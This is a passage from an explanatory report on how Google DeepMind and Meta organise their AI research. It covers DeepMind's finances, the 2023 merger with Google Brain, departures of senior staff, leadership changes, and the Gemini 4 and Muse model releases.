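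The two accounts also judge Hassabis differently. The people who spoke in 2025 included many current and former employees, and their account is largely about how his wish for control sometimes worked against Google's profits. Mallaby emphasises that Google's money freed DeepMind's scientists to do research with no immediate use, and that Google's ownership, which Hassabis had failed to escape, may now be his biggest advantage. The difference is probably due in part to their sources. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking to Hassabis, according to Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, while Alphabet did not make Hassabis available to the reporters. The book is therefore probably the better guide to what Hassabis wanted, and the former employees are probably the better guide to how he treated commercial work.

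The campaign for independence may have helped science by giving DeepMind another reason to take on problems like protein folding. People aware of Hassabis's efforts said he looked for more ways for DeepMind to distinguish itself because this would strengthen the case for independence. Three people recalled him telling staff to choose problems so large that solving them could win a Nobel prize. Google says a Nobel "has never been an end in itself".

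### What DeepMind's accounts show

DeepMind's British company publishes accounts every year, so outsiders can see more of its finances than they can for most corporate laboratories. It spent £54 million in 2015 and £164 million in 2016, according to City AM's *Google’s DeepMind tripled its multimillion pound spending on artificial intelligence tech talent*. In 2018 it lost £470 million, as Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* reported. Alphabet lent it money to continue and later forgave much of the debt when another company in the group waived a £1.1 billion loan, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020).

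DeepMind became profitable in 2020, when its revenue more than tripled while its costs rose by only 9 percent, according to TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021). The later figures in the table come from DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) and its accounts for 2024.

| Year | Revenue, all from Alphabet companies | Operating costs | Profit or loss |
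|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | £266 million | £717 million | −£477 million |
| 2020 | £826 million | £780 million | £44 million |
| 2021 | £1,365 million | £1,254 million | £102 million |
| 2022 | £1,081 million | £1,010 million | £61 million |
| 2023 | £1,527 million | £1,391 million | £113 million |
| 2024 | £1,325 million | £1,114 million | £174 million |

All of DeepMind's revenue came from other Alphabet companies, which paid it for research and development. A person with knowledge of DeepMind told CNBC that such payments "can be entirely arbitrary", as Becker's Hospital Review reported. A DeepMind spokesperson replied that its work across Alphabet was improving products and infrastructure used by billions of people.

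By 2022 at the latest, DeepMind set its fees by adding a margin to its expenses. In 2019 its revenue had covered only 37 percent of its costs, so the most likely explanation for its 2020 profit is that Alphabet began paying for nearly all of the laboratory's work through fees instead of loans.

Under this rule, DeepMind's revenue depends on what its research costs, not on what it is worth. If the margin is 9 percent, a project that costs £10 million brings DeepMind £10.9 million, whether it saves Google £1 million or £1 billion. In the 2022 accounts, revenue fell by £284 million because DeepMind had spent less on staff, including their shares, and so had less to charge for, not because the research had become less useful.

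The payments show how much Alphabet was willing to spend on DeepMind, and that it kept paying for a decade. They also confirm that DeepMind did not build a business with outside customers. To value the work, someone would have to estimate what Google would have earned or spent without it, which is fairly easy for data-centre cooling but close to impossible for AlphaGo.

DeepMind made a profit in every year from 2020 to 2024. Over that period its revenue was about £6.1 billion (more than $7.8 billion) and its operating costs were about £5.5 billion ($7.1 billion). Its filings also show more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital going into operating costs, but that figure cannot cover the same five years. It roughly matches all of DeepMind's costs since 2015, which total about £7.4 billion.

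DeepMind's recorded profits have not yet made up for its earlier losses. At the end of 2024 the company still had an accumulated deficit of £559 million, partly because it paid its parent a £175 million dividend in 2023.

The accounts are an incomplete record of the laboratory. They cover one British company, whose staff are employed by other Alphabet companies, and since the merger with Google Brain in 2023 they have covered only part of a larger organisation. They may also omit some of the cost of Google's chips, if DeepMind did not pay for all it used.

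### What Google gained and lost

From 2015 to 2022, the last full year before the merger, DeepMind's recorded costs came to about £4.9 billion. That is a large sum for one laboratory, but less than 4 percent of what Alphabet planned to spend on AI infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026. In return, Google gained a share in some of the decade's most important science, a large team with experience of difficult AI problems, and the person it later chose to lead its response to ChatGPT. Owning DeepMind also kept that team from working for a competitor, a benefit that did not depend on the laboratory producing anything Google could sell.

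The loss is harder to measure. Google had hired some of the world's best AI researchers, and for nine years they built very few products. The founders are partly to blame, because they kept their distance from Google, which could have used their work. Around 2019, according to four people familiar with the episode, Hassabis also declined a proposal from OpenAI's leaders that the two laboratories tell each other if either came close to AGI, and then work together. The proposal was mainly about safety, but Google might also have learned sooner from a closer relationship how quickly its future rival was advancing.

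Hassabis's colleagues deny that he neglects business. "Demis does care about the long term," DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, said in 2025. "But he's delivering on the short term." James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, has praised his habit of taking the most ambitious view of any problem. Nano Banana, an image editor, brought 13 million first-time users to the Gemini app in four days in 2025, which is strong evidence that Hassabis can lead product work. But it came out two years after Google stopped running DeepMind as a separate laboratory, so it isn't evidence that the old DeepMind was good at turning research into products. The best evidence for the earlier period is the work on cooling and batteries, which was useful but small.

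Google Brain is a rough comparison because it was part of the same company during the same years but was much closer to the products. Its researchers helped invent the transformer, which has had more commercial influence than anything DeepMind made, so a laboratory evidently does not have to be separate to produce fundamental research. DeepMind's separation seems to have mattered more for problems such as Go and protein folding, which no Google service needed solved.

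DeepMind's distance from the product teams also probably did not delay Google's chatbot, because LaMDA's developers worked inside Google and executives still held LaMDA back.

Running two laboratories meant that some work overlapped. Sifted lists generative models, which produce text or images, among DeepMind's fields, and Google Brain worked on them too. Such duplication can be useful while experiments are inexpensive, because two teams may try different ideas and one may notice what the other missed.

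Keeping the laboratory separate was also affordable for a long time because DeepMind spent most of its money on people. In 2018, staff accounted for £398 million of roughly £570 million in costs. A parent company can give researchers in another city their own budget without disrupting anyone else's work. The chips needed for large language models made this much harder, and in April 2023 Google DeepMind announced that DeepMind and Google Brain were merging. Some researchers later told Fortune (2026) that the new focus on Gemini was displacing the open-ended science that had attracted them to DeepMind.

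## Merging the laboratory with product work: Google DeepMind since 2023

Google kept its London laboratory, DeepMind, apart from its products for nine years, until it merged the lab with Google Brain in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Over the next two years it added more model builders and a large consumer app to the new organisation. One set of managers could now decide which abilities the next model needed and how many chips each project got. Researchers and product staff could work on the same family of models, and a finished model could reach users without passing between divisions. But researchers whose work didn't contribute to the next model now had to request compute from the people responsible for releasing it.

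### How Google joined the laboratory to its products

The main reason for the 2023 merger was a shortage of chips. Lichtenberg reports that Hassabis, who became head of the combined laboratory, later said it was "getting complicated having two groups" because of the compute they needed. He argued that even Google could not supply enough for two frontier projects. To illustrate, suppose a competitive model takes 80 units of compute and the company has 100. If two laboratories get 50 units each, neither can build the model, but a merged laboratory can.

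The company loses some variety by merging. If each of two independent projects has a 60 percent chance of concentrating on the abilities that turn out to matter, there is an 84 percent chance that at least one of them does. A merger therefore makes sense when the company has too few chips for two serious attempts, but less sense once it has enough. Alphabet's capital spending has since grown about sixfold, but the scale of competition at the frontier has grown too, so Google may be no closer to affording a second project.

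In April 2024 Google moved the remaining teams that built large models from Google Research, a separate division, into Google DeepMind. Pichai wanted to concentrate computing resources and give product teams a single place to go for models. The Responsible AI teams in Google Research also moved, to be closer to the people building the models. Google Research kept its own leader but narrowed its work to computing systems (including quantum computers), basic research on machine learning and algorithms, and applied science.

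The team behind the Gemini chat app joined the laboratory that October. In *The AI opportunity*, Pichai (2024) expected the move to improve feedback, put new models into the app faster and make post-training, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, more efficient. An app team in another division has to persuade the model's builders to fix a fault that users report, whereas a boss in charge of both teams can tell them to fix it. Search, which was in a division with advertising and maps, stayed outside the laboratory, as did Google Cloud.

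Google still had to get Gemini into the products that the laboratory did not run. In 2025 Pichai gave that job to Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, with the additional title of chief AI architect of Google. He moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and reported to Pichai in the new post. According to Cai, Kavukcuoglu had already been Google Cloud's main contact at DeepMind, and he became the central figure in deciding Gemini's direction while some of the laboratory's other leaders lost influence.

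Integration suits Gemini because each model replaces the one before, and O'Reilly and Tushman found no advantage in a separate unit for such work. Their findings don't support putting a project like AlphaFold under managers who have to release a chatbot.

### Gemini 3 and the missed releases

The merged laboratory had its best result in November 2025, when Gemini 3 overtook its rivals and Google added it to Search on the day of its release. Hassabis told Fortune that Google had regained the "shipping culture" it had 10 to 15 years earlier. Alphabet's shares ended 2025 up about 65 percent.

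Pichai credits the merger with speeding up Gemini. That is plausible, but Google's models took two and a half years after the merger to get ahead, and in that time the company also spent far more on chips. It also had an incentive to move faster because a rival threatened its main business. The merger, the spending or the competition might have been enough on its own.

Google soon lost its lead to better models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and it released no new large model after February 2026. At its developer conference in May, it promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and Nolan counts three missed deadlines. The model never came out. According to 鲍's *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, Google dropped it because it had not met internal targets. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, estimated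 that the computing for one frontier training run can cost up to $400 million, excluding researchers' pay.

Google was weakest in coding, especially in agents that carry out long programming tasks on their own. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, put its models about six months behind the best in this area in August 2026 and noted that most of the industry's compute was going to coding. Google acknowledged to Nolan that it needed to improve there.

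The business still did well. Cloud revenue grew 82 percent in a year, and by August the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that leading on models was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, but that Google could do very well without the best model because it also has the apps, the cloud service and the chips. This is a strength of an integrated company, but it also means that Google's leaders may learn rather late from sales figures that their research has fallen behind.

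### Who left, and why

In one week in June 2026, Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI and John Jumper, who had shared the Nobel prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also joined Anthropic. In August Jeff Dean, the laboratory's chief scientist and a co-founder of Google Brain, left with Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat to start Discovery Loop, a company in which Google has invested. According to Cyprus Mail, Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer had led Gemini's development together until recently.

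A wish to get away from product work doesn't explain the two best-known of these departures very well. Shazeer first left Google in 2021 because it would not release his chatbot, then came back, and by 2026 Google was releasing models constantly. Jumper moved to a company that makes its money selling language models, so he may have wanted more freedom than he had at Google, but he can't have been avoiding commercial work altogether.

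Besides money and burnout, employees cited concerns about who controls the laboratory's work. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned over the deal after arguing against it internally for months, and a group of London staff began trying to form a union in May. DeepMind's founders had not wanted to leave this kind of decision to one corporation. Once the laboratory's main output was also Google's main product, researchers who objected to a customer could do little except sign letters or leave.

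Google denied that low morale had delayed its models or that many people had left over the Pentagon deal. It said that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90 percent of people offered AI jobs had accepted, according to 凤凰网科技's *谷歌旗舰大模型难产背后* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Axios report. These figures are good evidence against a general exodus. But a turnover rate gives a new graduate and a leader of Gemini equal weight, so it is a poor measure of the damage from losing people like Shazeer.

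### The leadership change of August 2026

On August 5, 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand over the daily running of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He would work with Pichai on AGI strategy, advise on models and research, and spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he also leads. He wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted room to think about how to make it go well.

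Kavukcuoglu took over Gemini's development, frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. He reports directly to Pichai and remains chief AI architect. His title is senior vice president, so the laboratory no longer has a chief executive, though a Google spokesperson said he would have the final say on its major decisions. He is a longtime DeepMind scientist who started the deep learning team and helped lead the work on the Atari program.

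Pichai presented the change as a way to move faster on models while also shaping the future of AGI and science. In one respect it separates the two kinds of work again, since a different person is now responsible for each, but the division is very uneven. Hassabis was to have a small number of direct collaborators, while Kavukcuoglu got the laboratory, including its long-term research. Kavukcuoglu now decides whether a slow project keeps its researchers and also has to get Gemini into Google's products. In the multitask model of pay, a person with such a mixed job tends to favor the work that is easier to measure.

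Hassabis probably left the post voluntarily. Albergotti cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, who said that the move had been at least a year in the making and that he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. Cai's sources said that he had handed most of Gemini's management to his deputies soon after the project began in 2023, and that Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year. Two of the people who spoke to Nolan were more critical. One of them, an engineer, said he had never seen Hassabis walk around the area where people worked on Gemini. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View.

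The news shocked many employees, partly because Dean's departure became public within minutes. Google told Axios that the two events were not connected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*). Alphabet's shares fell 4 percent that day.

Several engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was being absorbed into the rest of Google and that power was moving from London to California. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and "research autonomy". At a meeting the next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that their daily work would stay the same.

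The engineers have the better case on formal independence. At the same meeting, staff learned that several nontechnical teams were moving from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. Their new leader worked in Mountain View and held a second post there.

A laboratory can lose its own lawyers or publicists while its scientists still choose their projects. The most worrying evidence about research autonomy concerns the people who had worked under Dean, Vinyals and the other departing leaders. Three of Cai's sources said some of these people had enjoyed unusual freedom to do research not directly related to training Gemini, and Google did not immediately explain what would happen to their teams or projects. Those researchers lost the senior people who had protected their work just as the laboratory was under the most pressure to catch up. OpenAI's Superalignment team had been in a similar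 position after Sutskever stopped coming to work.

### Gemini 4

Google announced its next large model eight weeks after the reorganisation. Kavukcuoglu described Gemini 4 Argon as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence, listing Google's weakest area, coding, first. According to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026), only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use it at first. Google also took part in the US government's voluntary checks before release, and it opened the model to everyone else in October. Safety testing therefore restored some of the delay between model and product that the mergers had removed.

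Artificial Analysis gave Argon the same overall score as GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's best model, and 23 points more than Google's previous large model. Google's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computing tasks, rose from about 4 percent to 57 percent.

Gemini 4 Carbon followed in late October. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first overall and second for coding agents, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and said Google had historically done poorly at coding. Carbon became generally available on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). A faster model, Hydrogen, came next, followed by Gemini 4 Neon, the fourth model in seven weeks. According to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), Neon scored 59 for coding agents, against 58 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. It cost $6.86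 per coding task, compared with $12.61 and $15.47 for the two Claude models.

| Date | Google's strongest released model | Overall standing, according to Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 | First, briefly |
| Early August 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Behind models from five or six other companies |
| September 30, 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google among the top three companies |
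| October 28, 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | First |
| November 18, 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | Third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 |

Some Google employees who had used Argon told Bloomberg that it did worse at real coding than its test results suggested, particularly in designing the visible parts of websites and apps. Two people thought its developers had focused too much on the tests. Google called these reports inaccurate, and another employee said people inside the company broadly agreed that the model was at the frontier. The complaints concerned Argon, and later models improved further. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that Neon also set records for daily use in both the Gemini app and Antigravity, Google's coding tool, but he would not give user numbers (interview summarised in Chinese in 财联社's *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？*, 2026). The records are encouraging because people do not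 usually keep using a coding tool that only does well on tests, but they may partly reflect Google's ability to put a new model in front of its existing users.

The recovery came too soon for the August reorganisation to explain most of it. Google had said before August that it was training Gemini 4, and Hassabis praised the model's progress in the message announcing his change of role. Kavukcuoglu was in charge of Gemini before and after the reorganisation. The new structure may have helped Google release models in quick succession in October and November, but Google developed Argon largely under the old structure.

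### Why Google fell behind

Some observers blamed Hassabis's interest in long-term science. Axios quoted the entrepreneur Dan Shipper, who argued that Hassabis cared more about research on subjects such as world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change, than about the coding ability Google needed to compete. DeepMind did pursue a wider range of research under him than its rivals did, and that research used people and chips that could have gone to Gemini.

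Accounts from inside the laboratory suggest a different cause. An engineer told Nolan that the mistake dated from the summer of 2025, when Google put its effort into protecting search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals worked on coding and agents. An employee who had helped train the models gave Axios almost the same explanation, though both accounts are anonymous and may come from one person. If they are right, Google neglected coding because it was focused on its existing products, not on the distant future.

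Integration may have made this mistake more likely. From October 2024 the laboratory ran a chat app, and the Gemini models also had to serve Search. The feedback loops that Pichai wanted brought in much more information about what chat and search users liked than about what programmers needed from an agent that most of them were not yet using. March's theory predicts this sort of error. Merging the two laboratories also meant that no second group was choosing its own direction. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a single main line of models too, and both chose coding earlier, so a company with one frontier project can evidently choose well.

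Google was short of compute. Pichai told investors in July that it would keep expanding its infrastructure to ease a shortage of TPUs that affected both model training and products. Google Cloud's customers were competing for the same chips. But a general shortage can't explain why coding in particular got too little, and Anthropic was ahead despite also being short of compute. Google has not published how it divides chips within DeepMind, so outsiders can't tell whether Gemini as a whole had less compute than its rivals, or had a similar amount that its leaders used on the wrong things.

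Two of Cai's sources blamed disagreement among those leaders as well as the shortage, and disagreement fits the facts better. Gemini had three technical leaders, with Kavukcuoglu above them and Brin pressing for his own priorities from outside the management structure. Rival groups can go on disagreeing after they are merged into one laboratory, and a shortage gives them more to disagree about. An engineer told Nolan that once a company realises it has missed something important, catching up "also becomes political". The evidence is thin because it rests on a few unnamed people, but disagreement would explain why a company with so many good researchers was slow to correct a mistake that its own engineers could see.

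Four of Cai's sources also blamed bureaucracy for slow releases. They are probably partly right, because a company whose products each have a billion or more users has more to check than a start-up. However, Google released three smaller Flash models in July while Gemini 3.5 Pro was unfinished. Slow approvals would have delayed those models too, unless Google reviews its largest models much more strictly. Google abandoned 3.5 Pro because the model wasn't good enough, which no change to the approval process would have fixed.

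Kavukcuoglu credits the faster progress since then to recursive self-improvement. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) explains that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug the next models. He gave no measurements, and Google's rivals use AI in the same way, so this alone would not explain why Google gained on them. But it does make Google's neglect of coding look more serious. Google had treated coding as one product among several, but a model that writes code well can also build experiments and find faults in training software, so a laboratory that falls behind on coding agents slows down its own research.

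Brin, who had been pushing resources toward self-improvement, seems to have recognised this before the reorganisation. At a meeting in April 2026 he urged hundreds of employees to move faster, and in the following months he pressed key staff to commit fully to Gemini. Such a push can give researchers who help build the next model more chips and better tools. Researchers studying something unrelated to Gemini may get the better tools but still lack the chips to run their experiments.

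Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that leading at the frontier was the top priority and that reaching AGI first remained Google's "north star". *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026) reports that he also thinks Google stays competitive partly by designing chips, building data centres and putting the models into its own products. Investors are less patient, and in October their alarm at Alphabet's plan to spend up to $205 billion in 2026 cut its market value by nearly $500 billion in a single day. Google's income could support a small group working on a different route to AGI for many years, but Kavukcuoglu would have to justify the group's use of chips while shareholders were asking when Gemini would pay for the chips Google had already bought.

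## Several AI groups in one company: Meta, with Microsoft for comparison

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has usually spread its AI work across several groups, whereas Google put its model builders and its chat app under one manager. By late 2025 Meta had a long-term research lab, a product group and a small team that trained its frontier models.

Separate groups can each hire and reward people in the way that suits their work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies they should. But the groups have to pass work to one another. Before a research idea can reach users, the model team has to risk part of an expensive training run on it, and a product team then has to find a use for the improvement. If each step succeeds half the time, users benefit from only a quarter of the good ideas. A group that turns an idea down also loses little, because most of the benefit would have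 gone to someone else.

### FAIR's research and Facebook's products

Facebook, now Meta, founded its research laboratory FAIR in December 2013 under Yann LeCun. LeCun had developed convolutional neural networks, which transformed image recognition, in the late 1980s, and he later shared the Turing Award. FAIR set out to understand intelligence and to make machines much more intelligent. It published its papers early and gave away much of its code and data, so outsiders could judge its work even when Facebook had no use for it.

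In a 2018 account of FAIR's first five years, Facebook listed research that had reached its services. FAIR spent three years developing a new translation method, and switching to this kind of translation raised accuracy by an average of 11 percent. Its fastText project cut the training time for some text-sorting models from days to seconds, and Facebook used it in 19 languages. FAIR also found ways to train image models much faster, and a separate applied team then used these methods to train on as many as 3.5 billion public images.

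A company's own anniversary list leaves out unsuccessful research, but it is good evidence that a laboratory with a very long-term aim can produce useful things along the way. Many of the successes were tools or parts that one product team could adopt without other teams having to change. That was easier when each service had its own models than it is when one frontier model serves them all.

Facebook also used software to make it easier to move research into products. In 2018, PyTorch 1.0 combined the researchers' tools with those that ran the products, so engineers could turn an experiment into a working service more directly.

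Even so, Meta decided to decentralise its AI work (Meta, 2022). The news site ForkLog quoted Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, as saying that centralised approaches reach their limits in "the last mile", the final step of fitting a technology into a product. FAIR moved into Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses, although The Decoder reported Bosworth as saying that FAIR's mission would not change. The change put many AI engineers closer to the products they served, but it helped FAIR less, because most research on reasoning or translation has no special connection with headsets.

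### The generative AI group and Llama 4

On February 27, 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a product group for generative AI. Ahmad Al-Dahle led it and reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. Longer-term research stayed outside the group. Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023) reported that Meta had done a lot of research on generative AI but had been more cautious than Microsoft and Google about using it in products. Meta's researchers had released LLaMA, a large language model, three days before the announcement.

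Within a year, Meta was combining FAIR with the product group, according to Fortune (2024), which compared the move to Google's merger of its own laboratories. Meta's merger seems to have been much looser, since FAIR was still a separate unit in the spring of 2025.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. There was a dispute over the customised version that had ranked so high on Chatbot Arena, and the public models did poorly against their rivals. Buntz found that by late October they ranked in the 80s and 90s for general text on the same site. Zuckerberg later said Meta was "not happy with the trajectory" it was on.

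It is hard to tell how much the structure contributed to this. Meta had experienced researchers, ample money and billions of users, so it is plausible that the company failed to bring them together. But a wrong technical choice could have produced the same result under any structure, and Google later abandoned a large model after merging its groups.

Meta first responded in May by separating its AI teams further, an arrangement that lasted about a month. Cox divided the work between an AI products team and a unit called AGI Foundations, which took over the Llama models. FAIR stayed outside both, but one of its multimedia teams moved to AGI Foundations. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025), Cox said he wanted to give each organisation more ownership while "minimizing (but making explicit) team dependencies". Making them explicit was sensible,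 but he could not reduce the main one very far, because the quality of Meta's assistant depended on the model it used.

### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Zuckerberg had already started looking for someone to rebuild the work. In April he called Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI. They talked for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports Zuckerberg's account of it from a podcast. The memo's first principle was that a company needs a few very good people instead of a large team, and the second was a willingness to start over.

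In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI and made Wang its chief AI officer. Zuckerberg put him in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The division combined the existing model, product and FAIR teams with a new laboratory for the next generation of models, according to a memo obtained by Fortune (2025). Meta staffed the new laboratory partly through its very large pay offers.

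In August Wang split the division into four groups, for research, training, products and infrastructure, whose leaders all reported to him. Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, ran products and applied research. Wang himself led the training group, TBD Lab (for "to be determined"). Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* describes it as a small team for training and scaling Meta's largest models. Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring* counted this as the fourth reorganisation in six months.

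| Date | Change | Where it left FAIR |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Meta moves AI teams into its product divisions | In the division for headsets and glasses |
| February 2023 | Meta forms a product group for generative AI | Outside the new group |
| January 2024 | Meta says it will combine FAIR with that group | Closer to products, but still a distinct unit |
| May 2025 | Meta separates AI products from AGI Foundations | Outside both, without one of its teams |
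| June 2025 | Meta forms Meta Superintelligence Labs | Inside the new division |
| August 2025 | Wang divides the division into four | One of several groups under Wang |

Investors were mostly interested in Meta's advertising business. It brought in $46.6 billion in the latest quarter, nearly all of the company's revenue, according to *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'* (Goldman, 2025). The analysts Goldman interviewed disagreed about whether Meta mainly wanted the most powerful models or more engaging apps.

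The October 2025 cut eliminated about 600 jobs, roughly one in six in the division, but spared TBD Lab. People familiar with the matter had told CNBC that the AI unit was bloated and that FAIR and the product teams were competing for compute. Wang told staff that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". That is probably true, but researchers and product teams also share ideas through conversations. A smaller division moves faster but loses some of those exchanges unless its managers take care to keep them.

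### LeCun's disagreement with the company

LeCun believed that Meta was concentrating on the wrong kind of AI. He thinks large language models will never reason and plan as well as people do (Smith, 2025, *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor*). He favours world models, which would learn from video and data about physical space instead of from text alone. He has said they may take about a decade to mature.

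This claim about language models could be wrong even if Meta treated its research laboratory badly. The part about reasoning already looks weaker than it did in 2025. Meta's next model scored 89.5 percent on a test of PhD-level science questions, and agents built on language models now carry out long programming tasks by themselves. Language models may still reach a limit later, and these results don't show that world models are a poor investment.

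Critics said Meta had deprived long-term research of resources in favour of commercial work. Former employees told Fortune that FAIR was "dying a slow death", and more than half of the people who wrote the original Llama paper left within months of publishing it. LeCun disagreed in the spring of 2025, calling the changes at FAIR "a new beginning" that would let it concentrate on long-term research. He had reported to Cox, but after June he reported to Wang, who was less than half his age and had built a data company rather than worked as a scientist.

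In November LeCun told colleagues that he planned to leave and start his own company. Futurism reported that he was unhappy working under Wang, and speculated that he probably felt insulted to see his laboratory shrink while Meta spent so much on newcomers. The scientific disagreement would have been enough to make him leave, since Wang's job was to build the kind of model LeCun thought had no future.

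Meta has always described FAIR as both a scientific laboratory and a source of better products. In *A Decade of Advancing the State-of-the-Art in AI Through Open Research* (2023), published for FAIR's tenth anniversary, Meta promised to keep sharing papers, code and models. In a longer history, it said that each of FAIR's main advances in object recognition had directly produced a large improvement in several products. Meta made this strong defence of FAIR's past work while giving the most important new work to other groups.

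A company could also accept LeCun's science and still refuse to fund it. If Meta discounted future benefits at 10 percent a year, a success ten years away would be worth 39 percent of its eventual value. At 25 percent, the rate of a company that fears it is falling behind, it would be worth 11 percent. Llama 4 had given Meta a reason to use the higher rate. But FAIR cost little compared with what Meta spent on data centres, so Meta could have kept it at full size in case the company was wrong about language models.

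### The model team and the product executives

TBD Lab got protection that FAIR no longer had. Tan (2025), in *Meta's new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company*, reported that Zuckerberg placed the lab beside his office to keep it away from the company's bureaucracy. The Financial Times' *Inside Alexandr Wang's bid to revive Meta's AI edge* reported that it had about 100 researchers. They worked in a secure area that required special badges, and staff from other teams occasionally tried to sneak in.

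A dispute soon began over what the new model was for. According to a New York Times report summarised by Slashdot, Cox and Bosworth wanted Wang's team to train it on Instagram and Facebook data to improve people's feeds and advertising. Wang replied that Meta should catch up with rival models before concentrating on products. Some of his researchers thought that many executives cared only about social media. Bosworth also reportedly had to cut $2 billion from Reality Labs' proposed budget to pay for Wang's team, though Meta denies this.

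Wang probably had the better argument for a company that had just fallen behind. Meta could later adapt a strong general model for advertising, whereas a model designed around feeds would have done little for its assistant. Better advertising would have paid off quickly, though, and Meta could have measured the gain within days. Wang seems to have got his way on which work came first, but the disagreement continued. In June 2026, people familiar with the leadership's discussions told the Financial Times that he still put better models first, while some other executives wanted to release products faster.

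In March 2026, a month before the first of the new models came out, Meta set up an applied AI engineering organisation under Maher Saba, who had worked in Reality Labs and now reported to Bosworth. An internal memo called its work "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster". Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, says that many people saw the new organisation as Zuckerberg's way of hedging his bets. Bosworth later took charge of the Agent Transformation Accelerator, which introduces AI agents into Meta's own work and, according to Meta's *Andrew ‘Boz’ Bosworth*, speeds up improvements to the company's core models. Bosworth, who had disagreed with Wang about how to train the model, now oversaw two groups involved in improving it. This may bring useful product knowledge into training, but it also means that more groups have to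 agree.

### The Muse models

TBD Lab's first major model, Muse Spark, came out on April 8, 2026. *Meta Tries to Light a Fire in AI Market* noted that the New York Times had reported a delay the month before. Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model, and the company said it matched the abilities of a Llama 4 model with less than a tenth of the compute. On a science test, it trailed the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which scored between 92.7 and 94.3 percent. It led on a difficult health test, with 42.8 percent against 40.1 for GPT-5.4, and *Life After Llama* reports that it also narrowly beat Claude on a test of web research. Meta acknowledged that the model was behind in coding and in long tasks that a model carries out by itself. Several employees whom Meta had asked to try it for software development still preferred Claude.

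Wang said that his team had developed Muse Spark "from scratch". According to people familiar with the project, an attempt to write completely new training software ran into difficulties, and the finished model used some of the code and data behind Llama 4. His remark annoyed people who felt that it denied the Llama team credit. The new group did use the old group's work, despite the separate offices and the badges. But the people who had done that work got little recognition, which gives them less reason to help next time.

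With Muse Spark, Meta also ended, at least for a time, the openness that FAIR had started. Anyone could download the Llama models, but Meta kept Muse Spark mainly for its own apps and offered it to only a few outside partners. Wang had argued internally for more emphasis on proprietary models. A company that sells advertising gains little by giving rivals a model. But when the model is closed, outside developers can't find its faults for free, and it is harder for them and others to judge the laboratory's work.

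The next releases came faster. Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). On September 8 Meta launched Muse, an app with a personal AI agent, which had more than 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks and became the most popular free app on Apple's store. In October it released Muse Wonder, the first of the laboratory's models that Meta calls frontier-class. These releases are a clear recovery from Llama 4. The app appeared five months after Muse Spark, which suggests that putting the model first did not delay products for very long.

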